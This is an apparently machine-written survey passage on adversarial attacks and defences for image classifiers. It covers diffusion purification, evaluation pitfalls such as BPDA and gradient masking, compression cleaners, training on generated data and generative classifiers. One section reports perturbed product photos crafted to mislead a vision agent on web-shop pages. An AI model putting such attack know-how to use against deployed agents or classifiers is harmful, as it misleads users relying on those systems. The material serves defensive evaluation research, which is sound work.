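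The next table shows how much DiffPure's measured accuracy depends on the attack. The first six rows come from the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, who took DiffPure's results from earlier papers. The last four come from *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which tested 500 ImageNet-style photographs. Its attacks, apart from plain PGD, used a three-step surrogate cleaner instead of DiffPure itself.

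| Dataset | Norm and ε | Attack | Gradient samples per step | Accuracy with DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | max, 8/255 | BPDA with EOT | not stated | 81.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | max, 8/255 | AutoAttack | 20 | 63.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | max, 8/255 | PGD with EOT | 20 | 46.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean, 0.5 | AutoAttack | 20 | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean, 0.5 | PGD with EOT | 20 | 79.5% |
| ImageNet | max, 4/255 | PGD or AutoAttack (sources differ) | 20 | 38.7% |
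| ImageNet-style | max, 4/255 | PGD on the bare classifier | 1 | 94.0% |
| ImageNet-style | max, 4/255 | BPDA with EOT | 5 | 84.2% |
| ImageNet-style | max, 4/255 | DiffAttack | 5 | 40.0% |
| ImageNet-style | learned similarity measure, 0.0258 | DiffBreak | 5 | 47.0% |

Estimates of how many CIFAR-10 images the same diffusion defence protects under the max norm range from 47% to 82%. Accuracy was 16 percentage points higher under AutoAttack, whose standard version is meant for classifiers without random choices, than under PGD with 200 steps and averaged gradients. High accuracy under AutoAttack is therefore weak evidence that a diffusion defence is secure.

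The accuracies in the last four rows cover only photographs that the classifier gets right on its own. DiffPure's accuracy on these was 95.2% without any attack. Plain PGD lowered it by about one point, and DiffAttack lowered it by 55 points. The 38.7% on ImageNet is a share of all images, including those that DiffPure gets wrong without an attack, and is a little over half of its clean accuracy. The attacks through the surrogate left a smaller share of the clean accuracy, which suggests that the 38.7% still overstated DiffPure's robustness, although the photographs and the number of attack steps also differed.

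Lee and Kim proposed an improved defence that cleans each image eight times, gradually increasing the noise. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) criticise them for testing it only with the attack that had defeated DiffPure, instead of designing a new one. In their own small test, PGD with a budget of 8/255 reduced the defence's accuracy to about 20%. The accuracy usually quoted for it on ImageNet is 42.2%, with a budget of 4/255.

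### Removal or randomness?

DiffPure's designers say it protects classifiers by removing the attacker's changes, but Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* that the protection comes mainly from randomness. The difference matters a great deal in practice, because a better attack gains little if cleaning removes the changes, but if random noise only hides the direction in which to change the input, an attacker can recover that direction by averaging more gradients.

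In the Gaussian example, the gradient of the cleaned score is the same on every run, so randomness does not hide it. In a deep network the gradient varies with the noise, so the gradient from one run may point in a poor direction for the next. Nguyen and colleagues found that adding noise during the reverse process raised accuracy under max-norm attacks but somewhat lowered accuracy on clean inputs. The gain under attack fits both explanations, since extra noise makes the gradient more variable and also masks more of the attack.

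Wang and colleagues tested the removal explanation with *response maps*, which show how a cleaner's output changes when its input changes slightly. They averaged the output for an unaltered image over ten runs. For each of five random noise patterns, they then added noise of ±16/255 to the pixels and averaged ten more runs. A pixel counted as *purified* if its output never moved more than 2/255 from the first average. It counted as *smooth* if its output always moved further than that and in the same direction, even though the noise had sometimes raised and sometimes lowered the pixel. All other pixels counted as *sensitive*.

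Relatively few pixels were purified, and many were smooth. Wang and colleagues conclude that cleaners rarely restore the original input and mostly redirect changes into a stable but different output. However, some of the smooth pixels may be artifacts of the method, because all five responses share one baseline, which is only an estimate when the cleaner is random. If the noise patterns had no effect, the baseline would still be the highest or lowest of the six averages a third of the time, giving all five responses the same sign. The 2/255 threshold excludes only some of these cases.

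The screenshot tests support the same conclusion more directly. After one diffusion method cleaned the web-shop pages, a median of 91% of a coarse perturbation's energy remained in the altered photo. The agent still chose correctly on 87.5% of pages under the worst of the attacks designed without knowledge of the cleaner, so the cleaner must have made the perturbation less effective without removing most of it.

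Randomness does not fully explain why the defence survived either. When the attackers in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* averaged eight noise draws per step instead of two, accuracy stayed the same with one diffusion method and fell by 2.5 points with another. It would probably have fallen further if noisy gradients were the only reason the defence survived. The check used only 20 pages, so it cannot settle the dispute.

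The response maps also show why BPDA works poorly here. BPDA usually approximates the cleaner with the identity function, which suits JPEG compression and simple blurring, but diffusion cleaners make large, structured changes even to clean images. In the Gaussian example, if the classifier weighs the fine pattern and the coarse feature equally, an attacker using the identity would perturb both equally, although only 10% of a change to the fine pattern survives cleaning.

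BPDA fooled the classifier on 78% of images cleaned with a mean filter and 54% cleaned with JPEG, but only 16% cleaned with DiffPure. It did better against some other diffusion cleaners, fooling the classifier on 64% of images cleaned with SSNI, which estimates a separate noise level for each image. Surviving BPDA is therefore probably weak evidence that a defence is secure.

Wang and colleagues' attack, PGDTransfer, is ordinary PGD with averaged gradients through the three-step surrogate. It succeeded on 58% to 91% of images, and 73% on average, against five diffusion cleaners it had never used. Their headline average of 80.4% also includes tests with blurring, JPEG and no defence. As with MagNet's secret autoencoders, keeping the cleaner private does not protect a classifier if the attacker can train on a similar one, although the attacker in these tests did know the classifier.

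### NADD: more noise and a pull back towards the input

Nguyen and colleagues responded to the re-evaluations by adding far more noise than DiffPure does. In their defence, NADD, the noise can have a standard deviation of 16, many times the range of the pixel values. So much noise would normally erase the class, so NADD steers the reverse process back towards the input. Each step combines two directions:

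(1 − w) · (denoising step) + w · (step towards x + u),

where w is a weight that shrinks as the noise decreases, and u is a random vector whose length lies between two limits. The aim is an image close enough to the input to keep its class but not close enough to restore the attack.

During an attack, however, x is the attacked image. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a change with a Euclidean length of about 1.7, but the researchers suggest an upper limit of about 0.5 to 0.6 for the length of u. The target x + u therefore still contains nearly the whole attack. To avoid restoring it, NADD turns off the pull towards x + u before the end, and the diffusion model finishes without it. When the researchers left the pull on throughout, robust accuracy fell almost to zero. Security probably depends more on the noise that remains when the pull is turned off than on the much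 larger amount added at the start.

NADD's evaluation is more thorough than DiffPure's. NADD needs only 29 reverse steps on ImageNet, so an attacker can compute full gradients without a surrogate process. The evaluation used PGD with 200 steps on CIFAR-10, averaging 20 gradients per step, as well as AutoAttack. It measured robust accuracy on 512 images.

| CIFAR-10, max norm, ε = 8/255 | Clean accuracy | PGD with EOT | AutoAttack |
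|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 90.1% | 46.8% | 63.1% |
| Lee and Kim's defence | 90.2% | 55.8% | 70.5% |
| NADD | 90.2% | 59.5% | 71.1% |
| Adversarial training (best of three) | 87.5% | 66.0% | 63.4% |

A defence is only as strong as its result under the most damaging attack, and by that measure adversarial training beats NADD by 63.4% to 59.5%, and by 66.6% to 60.0% on a larger network. The paper nonetheless reports that NADD outperforms adversarial training under AutoAttack. NADD does have higher clean accuracy in the table, and adversarial training has the advantage of being trained against the norm used in the test.

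Nguyen and colleagues' claimed record on ImageNet is doubtful. They report 44.2% accuracy under AutoAttack with ε = 4/255, against 42.2% for Lee and Kim's defence, but Räber and colleagues list the 42.2% as a PGD result, taken from Lee and Kim's paper. If that is correct, the comparison uses two different attacks, and on CIFAR-10 the choice between these attacks changed the diffusion defences' accuracy by 12 to 16 points. The two-point lead, measured on 512 images, is also about one standard error.

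The paper also presents 85.2% accuracy under BPDA as a strength, although BPDA is poorly suited to attacking diffusion cleaners. It leaves attacks tailored to NADD for future work. An obvious one would target NADD's pull towards the input, which restores information that the noise had erased.

### Cleaning by compression

Image compression also discards detail that an attack may rely on. Räber and colleagues tested learned compressors, which encode an image into a compact form and decode it again. Some decoders are trained only to keep the output close to the original image. Others are also trained for *realism*, meaning that their output should be statistically hard to tell from real photographs. If the compact form has lost the texture of a tree's leaves, a realistic decoder fills in plausible leaves. The compressors in the main tests are deterministic, so any protection they give cannot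 come from randomness.

One compressor, CRDR, lets the user set how realistic its output images are. When CRDR processed the inputs to an ImageNet classifier, the classifier's accuracy under the strongest attack tried, at ε = 4/255, was 16.3% with low realism and 34.5% with high realism. Part of the difference comes from clean accuracy, which was 46.0% with low realism and 61.7% with high realism. But the classifier also kept a larger share of its clean accuracy under attack with high realism, 56% compared with 35%.

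Most of these tests used only ten PGD steps. On a subset of 5,000 images, 400 steps reduced the realistic version's accuracy from 36.1% to 19.2% and the other version's from 16.2% to 7.7%. Räber and colleagues call CRDR's robustness comparable to that of diffusion methods, but they base this on the ten-step result of 35.9%. The longer attack weakens that comparison unless it would reduce the diffusion methods' accuracy as much.

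The compressor Hyperprior is an extreme example of gradient masking. Accuracy with Hyperprior was 78.9% after 400 steps of white-box PGD, almost the same as without an attack. Replacing its gradients with random numbers gave 79.2%, so the real gradients were useless to the attacker. Räber and colleagues then trained a separate network to imitate Hyperprior and used that network's gradients instead, which reduced accuracy to 1.0%, compared with 10.9% for BPDA with the identity. A trained stand-in may therefore succeed where the identity is a poor approximation.

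CRDR did not help classifiers that were already robust. It lowered the accuracy of each of the eleven leading RobustBench models it was placed in front of. PixelDefend had likewise added nothing to adversarial training.

### Screenshots read by AI agents

Classifier benchmarks use small images that mostly show one object. A screenshot is larger, and the right decision may depend on one photo or a few words in it. Diffusion cleaners usually shrink their input to 256 by 256 pixels, which can make text unreadable. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, shrinking the input lowered an agent's accuracy on questions about text in clean photographs by 35.7 points. Cleaning the full-size image in overlapping tiles, with a majority vote over 20 cleaned copies, reduced the loss to 4.0 points.

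The attack on the web-shop pages could change each pixel of one product photo by up to 64/255, which is clearly visible but leaves the product recognisable. An attacker who knew about the defence took 60 gradient steps through it, averaging over two noise draws at each step. The researchers tried two kinds of perturbation for this attacker, compared them with the attack made without knowledge of the defence, and kept whichever result was most damaging.

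| Defence | Pages | Accuracy, unaware attacker | Accuracy, attacker who knows the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide-and-Conquer, four passes | 60 | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| The same with more noise | 60 | 89.2% | 80.8% |
| Diffusion at a fixed noise level of 0.2 | 60 | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| SSNI | 20 | 45.0% | 30.0% |
| DiffCAP | 20 | 25.0% | 10.0% |
| JPEG compression | 60 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Added noise | 60 | 39.6% | 12.1% |

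Divide-and-Conquer adds more noise to the parts of an image that a vision model attends to most, and DiffCAP adds noise until the image's features become stable. SSNI and DiffCAP, which both adjust the noise to the input, did badly. SSNI's estimate hardly changed when an attacker altered a photo, because a coarse perturbation looks like ordinary content. Against attackers unaware of the defence, a fixed noise level with the same clean accuracy did 18 points better. Removing Divide-and-Conquer's attention mask made no clear difference, so most of the protection seems to come from the overall amount of noise.

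The four-pass diffusion method lost 30 points when the attacker knew about the defence, about as many as JPEG did. But it had started much higher, and it still finished 45 points ahead of the better of the two simple transformations. This is the strongest evidence in these studies that diffusion cleaning can outperform simple image processing against an attacker who knows about the defence.

The size of the lead is less certain. When the researchers extended the attack to 180 steps and added a restart on 20 pages, accuracy at the fixed noise level dropped by another 15 points, while the four-pass method lost only 2.5. In a separate check on ten pages, both methods still gave the right answer on about a third of pages at a budget of 128/255. An attack that can change each pixel by half its range should almost always succeed, so this one was probably still missing adversarial examples.

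### The cost of cleaning and of testing

A diffusion cleaner runs a large network many times for each image, not counting runs of the classifier or agent that receives the cleaned image.

| Method | Input | Graphics processor | Seconds per cleaned image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRDR compression | ImageNet | RTX 3090 | 0.015 |
| NADD | ImageNet | H100 | 1.08 |
| DiffPure | ImageNet | H100 | 4.13 |
| Lee and Kim, eight runs | ImageNet | H100 | 46.98 |
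| Divide-and-Conquer, 4 passes | web-shop page | H100 | 1.05 |
| SSNI | web-shop page | H100 | 12.35 |
| Divide-and-Conquer, 200 passes | web-shop page | H100 | 45.57 |

Voting over several cleaned copies multiplies these times. For Divide-and-Conquer, the web-shop tests combined four cleaned copies of each page, which took about 4 seconds of computing with the short version and 3 minutes with the long one. The long version was not clearly better against unaware attackers, with 88.3% accuracy compared with 87.5% for the short one. Räber and colleagues estimate that Lee and Kim's defence takes more than 7,000 times as long as the classifier alone, while CRDR makes the whole process take about four times as long.

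Slow defences are also harder to test. An attack with 20 steps and 20 gradient samples per step runs the cleaner 400 times per image. For Lee and Kim's defence, that would take more than five hours per image, or about 111 days for 512 images on one processor, not counting the backward passes. Processing several images at once would shorten this. The same calculation gives two and a half days for NADD. The surrogate attacks of Wang and colleagues took 2 to 5 minutes per image, which is one reason an attacker may prefer them.

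Outside researchers have attacked DiffPure, Lee and Kim's defence, SSNI and Divide-and-Conquer, and greatly reduced the accuracy of each. NADD's robustness figures come only from its designers. Räber and colleagues did not design the compressors they tested, but only their experiments support the claim that realism makes compressors harder to attack. The screenshot results for the four-pass method also come from the team that shortened it from 200 passes. For attackers unaware of the defence, that team confirmed its result on 273 further web-shop pages, where accuracy was 83.2%, and on a second model. But it tested attackers who know the defence on only one task, with 60 pages.

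## Does training on generated data make a classifier more robust?

A designer can use a generative model once, before training, to produce extra images for adversarial training. This changes the classifier's decision boundary, whereas the cleaning defences in the last two sections leave it unchanged and run a generative model on every input. The finished classifier runs as fast as one trained without the extra images. The first argument for the method is that linear classifiers can need far more data to become robust than to become accurate.

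### Why robustness takes more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied a simple model with two classes, y = +1 and −1, which are equally likely. An input x has d features and follows a Gaussian distribution with mean yθ and standard deviation σ in every direction. The vector θ has length √d, so its entries have a typical size of 1. The learner doesn't know θ and has to estimate it from n labelled examples, for instance with the linear classifier whose weights are the average

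w = (1/n) · (y₁x₁ + … + yₙxₙ).

They proved three results, in which c₁, c₂ and c₃ are constants that do not depend on d:

- *Accuracy is cheap.* If σ ≤ c₁d^(1/4), a single example is enough for this classifier to have an error of at most 1% on clean inputs, with high probability.
- *Robustness is possible with more data.* Under a max-norm budget ε between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4, the same classifier has a robust error of at most 1%, again with high probability, if n ≥ c₂ε²√d.
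- *No method avoids the cost.* If σ = c₁d^(1/4), θ is itself drawn from a standard Gaussian and n ≤ c₃ε²√d / log d, then every learning algorithm, linear or not, has an expected robust error of at least (1 − 1/d)/2. Always giving the same answer would do about as well.

For a fixed ε, the number of examples needed for robustness therefore grows roughly as √d, while one example remains enough for accuracy.

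This is because errors in the weights mostly cancel on clean inputs but add up under attack. With a million features, entries of θ equal to +1 or −1, σ = 15 and ε = 0.25, training on one example gives each weight its true value of ±1 plus a random error of about 15. On clean inputs, these errors mostly cancel, so the margin averages a million with a standard deviation of about 225,000, and the classifier errs on fewer than one input in 100,000. But an attacker lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁, and the 1-norm sums the absolute values of the weights, so the errors don't cancel. The 1-norm is about 12 million here, so the attack lowers the average margin of 1 million by 3 million and succeeds on practically every input. With nine examples, the error in each weight shrinks to about 5, but the attack still succeeds almost 60% of the time. With sixteen, it almost always fails.

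This explains why one estimator fails. The proof for all algorithms starts from the learner's best estimate of θ after seeing the examples, a vector z. As far as the learner can tell, new inputs from the two classes are centred on z and −z. If no entry of z exceeds ε in magnitude, the attacker can subtract z from every positive input and add it to every negative one. Both classes are then centred on zero, and the learner cannot use the data to tell them apart. The entries of z have a typical size of √(n/(σ² + n)), and the largest of the d entries is about √(2 log d) times that. It stays below ε as long as n is less than roughly ε²σ²/(2 log d). Since σ² is proportional to √d, this bound gives the √d in the theorem.

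The result depends on the kind of data. In a second model by Schmidt and colleagues, every feature is either +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many examples to become robust. A classifier that first rounds each feature to the nearer of the two values needs only one example, because rounding undoes any change smaller than 1. A rounding layer also reduced the number of examples needed on MNIST, whose images are almost black and white, but it made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

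CIFAR-10 shows the shortage of data that the Gaussian model predicts. A network that Schmidt and colleagues trained adversarially on it classified nearly all the training images correctly under attack, but only 47% of the test images. Without an attack, it classified about 87% of the test images correctly, so the failure to generalise was mainly in robustness.

However, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that, for Gaussian and binary data, extra examples can widen the difference in clean error between adversarially trained and ordinary models before eventually narrowing it. A designer therefore cannot count on extra data to recover the clean accuracy lost through adversarial training. This result doesn't contradict the theorem of Schmidt and colleagues, which concerns error under attack.

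### Extra inputs with guessed labels

Labelling images is expensive, and generated images often come without reliable labels. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) showed that robustness mostly requires more inputs, not more labels. They scaled the same Gaussian model so that n₀ labelled examples give a clean error of at most one third. Their method, *self-training*, trains a linear classifier on these examples and uses it to guess labels for a much larger set of unlabelled inputs. It then multiplies each of those inputs by its guessed label and averages the results to get the final weights.

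Wrong guesses do little harm. If a third of the guesses are wrong, they cancel an equal number of correct ones, so the average is about θ/3 plus random error. Dividing all the weights by three does not change a linear classifier's boundary. The random error is three times as large relative to the θ term, but using nine times as many inputs makes up for that. The guesses also favour the first classifier's own direction, which matters little when there are many other directions. Carmon and colleagues prove that the robust error falls to 0.1% or less with n₀ labelled examples and 288ε²√(d/n₀) · n₀ unlabelled ones, provided that ε²√(d/n₀) exceeds a constant. Their corresponding bound for correctly labelled data is 4ε²√(d/n₀) · n₀, so guessing multiplies the bound by 72 but does not change how it grows with d.

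Zhai, Cai and colleagues give a more general reason in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019). They split the robust error into the usual error on clean inputs and a second part that measures whether the prediction stays the same when the input changes slightly. A learner can reduce the second part without labels.

For their main experiment, Carmon and colleagues selected 500,000 photographs resembling CIFAR-10 from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 came. Adding these to robust training with ε = 8/255 raised accuracy under the strongest attack they tried from 55.4% to 62.5%, and clean accuracy from 84.9% to 89.7%. Ordinary training on the same enlarged set gave 96.4% clean accuracy but 0% under attack, so extra data alone does not make a network robust.

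On photographs of house numbers, adding images with guessed labels improved robustness almost as much as adding them with true labels. At ε = 4/255, robust accuracy was 75.3% without the additional 531,000 images, 86.0% with guessed labels and 86.4% with true ones. In further tests on CIFAR-10, 100,000 extra photographs gave about half the benefit of 500,000, and the method still helped noticeably when only half of the extra photographs were relevant.

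### When can generated data stand in for real data?

Carmon and colleagues' photographs contained new information about what airplanes or cats look like. A generator trained only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images has no such extra source, because the classifier is trained on the same images. Xing, Song and Cheng (2022), in *Why Do Artificially Generated Data Help Adversarial Robustness?*, analysed linear and logistic regression under Euclidean attacks to explain why the generator's images can still help.

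In linear regression without attacks, guessed labels are useless. The extra points lie on the line already fitted to the labelled data, apart from random noise, so fitting the line again gives essentially the same result. Under attack, the best weights also depend on how the inputs vary. If the inputs are Gaussian and the features are uncorrelated, the best robust weight for a feature with variance s² is its ordinary weight multiplied by

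s² / (s² + λ),

where λ depends on the strength of the attack. With λ = 0.5, a feature with variance 1 keeps two thirds of its weight, but one with variance 0.01 keeps only 2%. A robust model should mostly ignore directions in which real data hardly vary, because an attacker can move the input along them as easily as along any other. To find these directions, the learner needs inputs but no labels.

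Xing and colleagues divide the remaining error mainly into *label error*, from wrongly guessed labels, and *generator error*, from the difference between generated and real inputs. Label error grows more slowly with attack strength than the error of ordinary adversarial training, which is why extra inputs help most under strong attacks. The part of generator error due to random variation disappears as the number of generated inputs grows, but the part due to a systematic difference from the real data remains. A few inputs from a poor generator may therefore help, but a great many may do harm unless training gives them less weight. In their model, more generated inputs always help when given the best weight.

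A generator trained on the same examples as the classifier can still help if it is designed around a correct assumption that the classifier's training does not use. For example, nearby features may be correlated and distant ones nearly independent, as is often roughly true of pixels. A generator built on this assumption represents the variation of the inputs more accurately than the raw examples do, and the classifier benefits by training on its samples. Xing and colleagues prove this for a Gaussian generator. Image generators may help for the same reason, since their architecture also reflects assumptions about images, but the proof does not extend to them.

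They also tested the weighting on 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 pictures of airplanes and cars. Half of the added pictures showed other airplanes and cars, and half showed unrelated objects, which stood in for the output of a poor generator.

| Pictures added | Robust accuracy, equal weight | Robust accuracy, best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 78.5% | 78.7% |
| 2,000 | 76.1% | 79.6% |
| 4,000 | 81.7% | 84.3% |
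| 18,000 | 86.2% | 87.5% |

With equal weights, adding 2,000 pictures gave worse results than adding 200, although the difference could be due to chance. The drop disappeared with the best weight.

### From a generator to a training set

Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, turned this idea into a method for deep networks. They started by training a generative model and an ordinary, non-robust classifier on the CIFAR-10 training images. They then generated a million images, 100,000 per class, and labelled them with the classifier, which was 95.7% accurate on the test set. A designer can filter the images at this point, as Carmon and colleagues did with a classifier that had an eleventh class for pictures belonging to none of the other ten. Finally, adversarial training on a mixture of real and generated images minimises

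α · (average over real images of max L(x + δ, y)) + (1 − α) · (average over generated images of max L(x′ + δ, y′)),

where x′ is a generated image, y′ its guessed label and α the weight of the real images. Both maxima run over all changes δ within the budget, and PGD with ten steps approximates them. The attack thus perturbs the generated images in the same way as the real ones.

Gowal and colleagues compared five sources of images. The simplest was a Gaussian distribution fitted to the pixels of each class, which produces coloured blurs. The others were VDVAE, a variational autoencoder; BigGAN and StyleGAN2, which are GANs; and DDPM, an early diffusion model. The classifier was a Wide ResNet-28-10, which has 28 layers and ten times the usual width. The *Fréchet inception distance* (FID) compares statistics of the features that another network extracts from generated and real images, and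 is lower for more realistic collections. Coverage is the share of test images that are the closest match for at least one generated image.

| Source of extra images | FID | Coverage | Robust accuracy, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 54.4% |
| Gaussian fit | 117.6 | 12.2% | 55.4% |
| VDVAE | 26.4 | 33.8% | 55.5% |
| BigGAN | 13.8 | 39.1% | 56.0% |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.6 | 48.3% | 58.2% |
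| DDPM | 3.2 | 49.1% | 60.7% |

Even the blurs helped slightly when real images made up 80% of each training batch. Gowal and colleagues explain this by proving that a network of unlimited size can become as robust as one trained on the true distribution if the labelling classifier is right on all realistic images, the generator never produces adversarial examples for that classifier, and every kind of realistic image has some chance of appearing. Unrealistic images then take up some of the network's capacity but do not stop it from becoming as robust. Real networks have limited capacity, so they benefit from a generator that produces a larger share of realistic images. Even a labelling classifier with only 74.5% accuracy led to a robust accuracy of 58.2% with DDPM images.

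StyleGAN2 has a better FID than DDPM but gives 2.6 points less robust accuracy, so realism does not fully explain the gain in robustness. Gowal and colleagues suggest that StyleGAN2 slightly memorises the training set, because its images lie a little closer to training images than to test images. But that difference is only about one percentage point, and the two models' coverage is almost the same. These measures rank the generators in the right order but do not explain the size of DDPM's lead. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) examines more directly how well robustness learned on synthetic data carries over to real data, and how to select generators or single images on that basis.

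### Progress on CIFAR-10 and its limits

Gowal and colleagues also increased the size of the network and the number of images. The figures below are for ε = 8/255 in the max norm. Robust accuracy is the lower of the accuracies under AutoAttack and a second strong suite of attacks. AutoAttack suits these networks well because they make no random choices.

| Network | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
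|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet-70-16 | none | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 86.0% | 60.7% |
| Wide ResNet-70-16 | 1 million | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 100 million | 87.4% | 58.5% |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 100 million | 87.5% | 63.4% |
| Wide ResNet-70-16 | 100 million | 88.7% | 66.1% |

The best network beat every entry that RobustBench then listed for this budget, including those trained on extra photographs. This mattered in practice because 80 Million Tiny Images, a source of such photographs, had been withdrawn over offensive content. But returns diminished quickly. For the largest network, the first million generated images added 6.4 points and the next 99 million added only 2.5, even though training also ran five times as long. Network size also mattered, since the small ResNet-18 gained almost eight points from 100 million images but still finished well behind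 the largest network with one million.

In 2023, researchers replaced DDPM's images with those of EDM, a newer diffusion model, and kept the training method almost unchanged. People cannot tell the two models' images apart, but EDM's FID was 1.97, compared with 3.17 for DDPM. With 50 million EDM images, a Wide ResNet-70-16 reached about 71% robust accuracy and about 93% clean accuracy. Small statistical differences between generated and real images apparently matter when a network trains on millions of generated images, even though people cannot see these differences in any single image. This fits the analysis by Xing and colleagues, in which a systematic difference does not average out.

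In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues measured how robustness depends on network size, the amount of data and the quality of the generated images. Their best network reached about 74% accuracy under AutoAttack. Extrapolating from their measurements, they predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90% and that it would be impractical to get far beyond 74% by scaling alone. They also asked people to label images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that human accuracy under this attack is also close to 90%. The attack had changed some images so much that they no longer showed the original class. Part of the remaining error at a budget of 8/255 on such small images may therefore be due to the benchmark rather than the classifier.

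The benefit varies more on other datasets. Gowal and colleagues' method raised robust accuracy from 30.0% to 33.5% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and from 56.8% to 60.9% on images of house numbers. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, robust accuracy rose from 21.6% to 26.7%, but the generator had trained on ImageNet itself, so some of this gain may come from outside data. On the full ImageNet with ε = 4/255, five million generated images raised robust accuracy only from 44.4% to 45.3%. This gain could be small because ImageNet already has over a million training photographs, or because its images are harder to generate well.

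### Training against a learned attacker

A generator can also produce adversarial perturbations instead of whole images. In the Generative Adversarial Trainer, which Lee and colleagues proposed in 2017, the generator learns to fool the classifier while the classifier learns to resist the perturbations.

For a two-class linear classifier and a max-norm budget of ε, a perfect generator outputs the perturbation −yε · sign(w), so training on its output is the same as exact adversarial training. An imperfect generator gives less protection. If all the weights have the same size and the generator gets the sign wrong for 10% of them, its perturbation shifts the score by 0.8ε‖w‖₁ instead of ε‖w‖₁. The classifier is then trained against a budget of 0.8ε, although the attacker has the full ε.

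A deep network can also lower its training loss by moving its weak points to places that the generator has not learned to attack. Networks trained on FGSM examples failed against PGD in a similar way. Lee and colleagues reported that their method made classifiers more accurate on ordinary CIFAR images. This is useful, but it doesn't show that the classifiers would withstand a thorough search for adversarial changes to each image.

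### Training on adversarial examples inside the generator's range

Stutz and colleagues searched for adversarial examples among the images that a generative model G can produce. Their attack adds a change ζ, of size at most η, to the latent code z, choosing ζ to maximise the classifier's loss L(G(z + ζ), y), where y is the correct label. They then trained the classifier to label the resulting images correctly. They found that this training improves accuracy on clean test images but does not make the classifier robust to ordinary pixel attacks.

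The linear case shows why. If G(z) = Az + d, the worst change to the code shifts the score by η‖Aᵀw‖₂, so training penalises only the part of w that affects images the generator can produce. Take the generator G(z) = (z, z) from the section on autoencoders, for which Aᵀw = w₁ + w₂, and three classifiers without a constant:

| Weights w | w₁ + w₂ | Score at (1, 1) | Max-norm budget to reach the boundary |
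|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| (3, −1) | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| (100, −98) | 2 | 2 | 0.01 |

All three classifiers give the same score to every image the generator can produce, so training on those images gives no basis for choosing between the classifiers. An attacker who changes pixels directly can produce images outside the generator's range, and needs a budget 100 times as large against the first classifier as against the last. Gowal and colleagues' method avoids this problem because it uses the generator only for starting points and then lets PGD change each pixel freely.

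### Cost, other norms and unrestricted attacks

Training on generated data requires a lot of extra computation, all of it done by the designer. Gowal and colleagues' longest runs processed the equivalent of 2,000 passes through the 50,000 original images, or 100 million images. Ten PGD steps and one update per image add up to 1.1 billion forward and backward passes through the classifier. If a diffusion model needs 100 passes per image, generating 100 million images takes another 10 billion passes. But the designer does this work only once, and others can reuse the images, since Gowal and colleagues published theirs. A cleaning defence, by contrast, adds computation for every input it processes.

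More data also does not widen the set of attacks that a classifier can withstand. Gowal and colleagues trained separate networks for the max norm and the Euclidean norm, and generated images helped with both. For a Euclidean budget of 128/255, they raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 74.5% to 78.3%. But robustness in one norm can be a poor guide to robustness in the other. The linear classifier from the first section, with 784 weights of ±0.05 and a score of 3, has a max-norm distance of 0.077 to its boundary and a Euclidean distance of 2.14. A classifier with the same score but a single non-zero weight of 30 has a distance of 0.1 in both norms. The second classifier is more robust in the max norm, but a Euclidean attacker needs less than a twentieth of the budget to defeat it than to defeat the first.

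The accuracies above cover only changes within a norm budget, so they are no evidence that training on generated data protects against unrestricted adversarial examples. The classifier trains on millions of whole generated images, but random sampling rarely produces one that fools a classifier. Gowal and colleagues rely on this rarity when they trust an ordinary classifier to label the images. An attack such as AdvDiff steers the generator towards the rare failures, which are almost absent from the training set. Even training on AdvDiff's own images, as described earlier, gave only limited protection against it.

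## Is a classifier built from a generative model harder to fool?

The networks in the previous section learn directly where one class ends and the next begins. Classifiers of this kind are called *discriminative*. A *generative classifier* instead learns p(x | y), the probability of an input x under each class y, and applies Bayes' rule:

p(y | x) = p(x | y) p(y) / p(x),

where p(y) is the share of all inputs that belong to class y. Because p(x) is the same for every class, the classifier picks the class with the largest p(x | y) p(y). Its designers hope that an attacker will have to make an input resemble another class, instead of just pushing it across a boundary.

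### When Bayes' rule gives a linear classifier

*Linear discriminant analysis*, one of the oldest generative classifiers, models two classes as Gaussians with different averages, μ₁ and μ₀, but the same covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features vary together. The logarithm of p(x | y) is −½(x − μ_y)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ_y) plus a constant. When one class's logarithm is subtracted from the other's, the terms that are quadratic in x cancel, which leaves

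log [p(x | 1) p(1)] − log [p(x | 0) p(0)] = w·x + b, with w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀).

The boundary is flat, so the distance formulas from the first section apply. Given enough data from these two Gaussians, logistic regression would learn the same weights, so the generative model by itself gives no protection.

Suppose two equally common classes have means (3, 0.3) and (−3, −0.3), and their features are uncorrelated with variances of 1 and 0.01. The linear classifier built from this model has weights 6/1 = 6 and 0.6/0.01 = 60. At the centre of the first class the score is 36, so an attacker needs a max-norm budget of 36/66 ≈ 0.55 to reach the boundary. If the classifier used only the first feature, the attacker would need a budget of 3. Adding the second feature reduces the error rate on clean inputs from about 1 in 740 to about 1 in 90,000, but its low variance gives it a large weight, which the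 attacker can exploit. The model already matches the data exactly, so improving it would not make the classifier harder to fool.

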